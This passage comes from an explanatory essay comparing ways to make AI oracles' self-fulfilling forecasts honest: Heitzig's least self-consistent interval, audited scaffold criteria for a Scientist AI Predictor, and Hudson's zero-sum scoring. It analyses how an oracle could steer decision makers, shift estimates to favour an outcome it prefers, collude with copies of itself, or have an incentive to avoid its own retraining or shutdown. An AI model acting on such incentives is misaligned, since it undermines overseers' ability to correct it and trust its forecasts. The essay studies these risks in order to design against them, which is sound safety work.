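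Heitzig also offers a variant that treats failure and success alike. It starts from the baseline together with every single-number answer that would come true if announced. For the founder, it gives the range from 10% to 90%, which is much less informative. The founder ends up with a chance of about 41% after being told this range. Heitzig calls the choice between the two versions a real modelling decision and leaves open which is better, so designers keep some discretion.

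### When the answer is a plain interval

A range with stray points attached is awkward to report, and it can be hard to compute. Each step may have to consider every subset of the previous set, so the number of values can grow from 4 to 16 and then to 65,536. Heitzig's remedy is to allow only intervals. He proves that the smallest self-consistent interval has a simple form under three conditions:

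- The reaction to a single announced probability is continuous.
- It never falls when the announced probability rises.
- Announcing a range never causes a reaction outside the range of reactions to the individual values in it.

The interval then runs from the baseline to the self-consistent value that people would reach by announcing the baseline, then announcing the resulting value, and repeating this. With the founder's reactions to single values, this sequence is roughly 40%, 31%, 23%, 17%, 14%, and eventually 10%, so the answer is "10% to 40%". In the full example, the pull towards 40% breaks the third condition, but the interval is still 10% to 40% because the pull never takes the outcome outside it. This follows from Heitzig's formula, though he doesn't compute it.

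In the petrol market, the same theorem gives an interval from 20% to 33.3%, assuming readers react to ranges as the third condition requires. The lower end is the counterfactual oracle's answer and the upper end is the self-consistent one. So the interval includes both the counterfactual answer and the one that repeated forecasting would lead to.

The dam example violates the conditions because the engineers' reaction jumps at 10%, but a smallest interval still exists. If the engineers respond to any report by either repairing the dam or leaving it alone, the interval is 1% to 30%. This interval is correct, but it is a less useful warning than the single figure of 30%.

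### What the set still depends on

The rule removes the oracle's choice only if somebody has already estimated *f*. Near a threshold, a small error in that estimate can greatly change the interval. If the founder's baseline were 79%, the interval would be 10% to 79%, but at 81% it would be 81% to 90%. Heitzig argues that this jump reflects the situation itself, because the company's prospects divide at 80%. That seems right, but it means that an oracle with a hidden preference could still get the outcome it prefers by shifting one estimate by two points.

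Overseers would struggle to catch this because the scorer has data only on what happened after the report the oracle made, not on what would have happened after the others. Heitzig lists how to learn the reactions to these unmade reports as an open question. The blank-screen oracle has the same difficulty, but there are many more cases here because the calculation needs reactions to silence, to single numbers and to ranges that nobody has ever announced. Random erasure would at least provide data on the baseline.

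The method extends to several quantities at once, but the computation required grows quickly with their number. Heitzig approximates the answer with shapes whose sides face a fixed list of directions. For three quantities and a guaranteed accuracy of 0.05, his bound requires about 47 million directions. His paper is a single-author preprint with proofs and computed examples, but no tests on a trained predictor or on human readers.

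### Criteria that people write down

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* keeps the choice but assigns it to the scaffold, which must follow audited criteria. Acceptable criteria include the training loss, calibration on the fixed dataset, how closely an announcement matches its consequences, and the predicted probability of a harmful event.

Most of these give no basis for choosing among the founder's three answers. All three match their consequences exactly, and the training loss and calibration measure the Predictor, not the announcement. Predicted harm does differ among the answers, so if the designers count the startup's failure as the harm, the scaffold announces 90%. For the newspaper's forecast of a bank run, it announces 10%.

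These seem to be the answers most people would want, and Heitzig's least set can't favour them. But the scaffold is now steering events towards an outcome. Bengio and colleagues accept this because the steering follows a written rule that people can inspect. Heitzig suggests replacing the rule with his least set, which requires no view about which outcomes are good. He notes, however, that their scaffold releases a single output, while his method reports a set.

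If no announcement matches its consequences, the scaffold can release the one that comes closest. For the dam, that is a forecast just above 10%. The engineers then repair the dam, which lowers the risk to 1%, so the forecast is wrong by about 9 percentage points. A forecast of 10% or less would be wrong by at least 20 points. However, the engineers never learn that the risk without the repair was 30%. An explicit criterion can therefore produce answers that its designers didn't foresee.

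### Forecasts for each possible decision

Operators can avoid these loops by asking what would happen under each possible action, if their choice of action is the only way a forecast can affect the outcome. But as the earlier example from Othman and Sandholm showed, an oracle can then gain by steering a decision maker away from the better action.

Heitzig's set of probabilities doesn't help with this. Once the action is fixed, the forecast has no further influence, so the set shrinks to a single number, and his rule doesn't reward honesty about the actions nobody takes. Hudson instead has at least two predictors answer the same question and gives each its own accuracy score minus the average score of the others, so the resulting scores always add up to zero.

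Take Othman and Sandholm's two actions again, with true chances of success of 50% for A and 25% for B. Both predictors are honest about B. The decision maker is *optimistic*, meaning she believes the more favourable forecast for each action. She then takes the action that looks best on those forecasts.

| Reports about A | Action taken | First predictor's expected score | Second predictor's expected score |
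|---|---|---|---|
| Both say 50% | A | 0 | 0 |
| First says 20%, second says 50% | A | −0.09 | +0.09 |
| Both say 20% | B | 0 | 0 |

A single oracle gained by steering her to B because B's outcome has a lower variance. Here the lower variance helps both predictors equally, so the benefit cancels out. The last row can't persist if each predictor tries to maximize its own score, because either one could switch to 50%, get A chosen and earn 0.09. Optimism also protects her against exaggeration. If both predictors say that B has a 60% chance, either one can gain about 0.12 by correcting its forecast to 25%, which doesn't change her choice.

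Hudson proves that this works in general when all the predictors know the true probabilities. In every equilibrium, where no predictor can do better by changing only its own report, the decision maker takes the action she most prefers and every predictor reports honestly on that action. A second theorem covers symmetric scoring rules, which treat all outcomes alike, so designers don't have to specify which ones are good. Any symmetric rule that guarantees the same behavior must be zero-sum, so ordinary accuracy scores are unlikely to produce honest advice about decisions by accident.

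Forecasts for the other actions are less reliable. Predictors gain nothing by lying about them, but they may also lose nothing unless the lie is large enough for a rival to exploit. The decision maker can strengthen the incentive to be honest by choosing partly at random. An earlier scheme by Chen and colleagues required her to give every action some chance, including disastrous ones. Under Hudson's rule, she can limit the randomisation to actions she would be willing to risk if she knew the truth.

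The list of actions must also be detailed. Hudson gives the example of a professor who asks about restaurants but not about dishes. A predictor could forecast that she won't enjoy her meal, leading her to order something cheap that she doesn't enjoy. More detail makes the list longer, but a search that repeatedly halves it needs only about ten comparisons for 1,000 actions.

### How far the competition can be trusted

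The experiments use the small networks described earlier, which learned to steer a simulated decision maker towards predictable actions. The decision maker's utility levelled off early when Hudson trained the networks on ordinary accuracy, but accuracy and utility both kept rising when Hudson used the zero-sum score from the start. The paper presents these results as curves without summary figures, and reports no major change when the decision maker averaged the forecasts or when more than two predictors competed. Hudson published the work at the AAAI conference in 2025, so it has had more outside scrutiny than Heitzig's preprint, but the curves are not evidence about large models.

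The theorem assumes that the predictors have the same knowledge. If one knows more than its rival, it can gain by misreporting. As an invented example, suppose the true chances are 50% for A and 30% for B, and one predictor knows this while its rival believes 45% for A and 46% for B. If both report what they believe, the decision maker takes A, and the better predictor earns 0.0025. If the better predictor instead reports 40% for A, she takes B, where the rival is off by 16 points, and the better predictor earns about 0.026. Running two copies of one model makes such gaps in knowledge smaller. Hudson's experiments did this, with random changes inside the network to make the copies' predictions differ.

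The other main worry is that copies could collude. The theorem assumes that each predictor treats the other's report as fixed. Two predictors that always give the same answer score exactly 0 whatever they say, as in the last row of the table. They can't raise their combined score by lying together, but if they share any other goal, they can pursue it without lowering their scores. Copies that treat their own choice as evidence about each other's might do this without communicating. Zero-sum scoring therefore removes one reason to manipulate people, but relies on the predictors having no others.

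The Scientist AI Predictor doesn't need this competition if its training works as intended, because its training never rewards it based on which action people choose. Its forecasts for untried actions may still be wrong, since nothing tests them. Hudson's rule is the only one of the three that addresses a score-maximising predictor's incentive to influence people's choice.

### Who decides whether to retrain

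The three rules put the discretion in different places:

| Rule | Who settles the matter | What overseers can inspect and change | Where hidden discretion may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least self-consistent set | A fixed rule, then whoever narrows the set down | The rule, including the choice of the even-handed variant | Estimated reactions to reports nobody has made |
| Audited criteria | The people who write the criteria | The criteria and the code that applies them | The Predictor's estimates of harm |
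| Zero-sum scoring | The person who chooses the action | The scoring rule and the list of actions | Unequal knowledge, or a goal that the predictors share |

Suppose the operators ask whether they will retrain the oracle by March, and they tend to follow the forecast. A forecast of either 10% or 90% would come true if announced. With no announcement, the chance is 40%, and repeatedly updating the forecast from there moves it towards 10%. Announcing the least interval, 10% to 40%, favours neither outcome by design, but it makes retraining sound unlikely only because the baseline happened to be 40%. Under audited criteria, the result depends on the definition of harm. If harm means an interruption to the service, the scaffold announces 10%. If it means a faulty oracle staying in use, the scaffold probably announces 90%. Overseers can read and change that definition, which is an advantage, but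 they have to notice that it determines whether the system gets corrected.

Hudson's approach suggests that the operators would do better to ask how many serious errors there will be if they retrain the oracle and how many if they don't, and then make the decision themselves. Zero-sum scoring may also weaken a predictor's incentive to avoid shutdown, although Hudson doesn't discuss this. Two equally good zero-sum predictors each have an expected score of 0 over 100 further questions, however hard the questions are, whereas the factual oracle in the earlier example had an expected score of 80. If one predictor is better by 0.01 points per question, its expected score is 1, so it still has an incentive to stay on, but a much smaller one than the factual oracle has.
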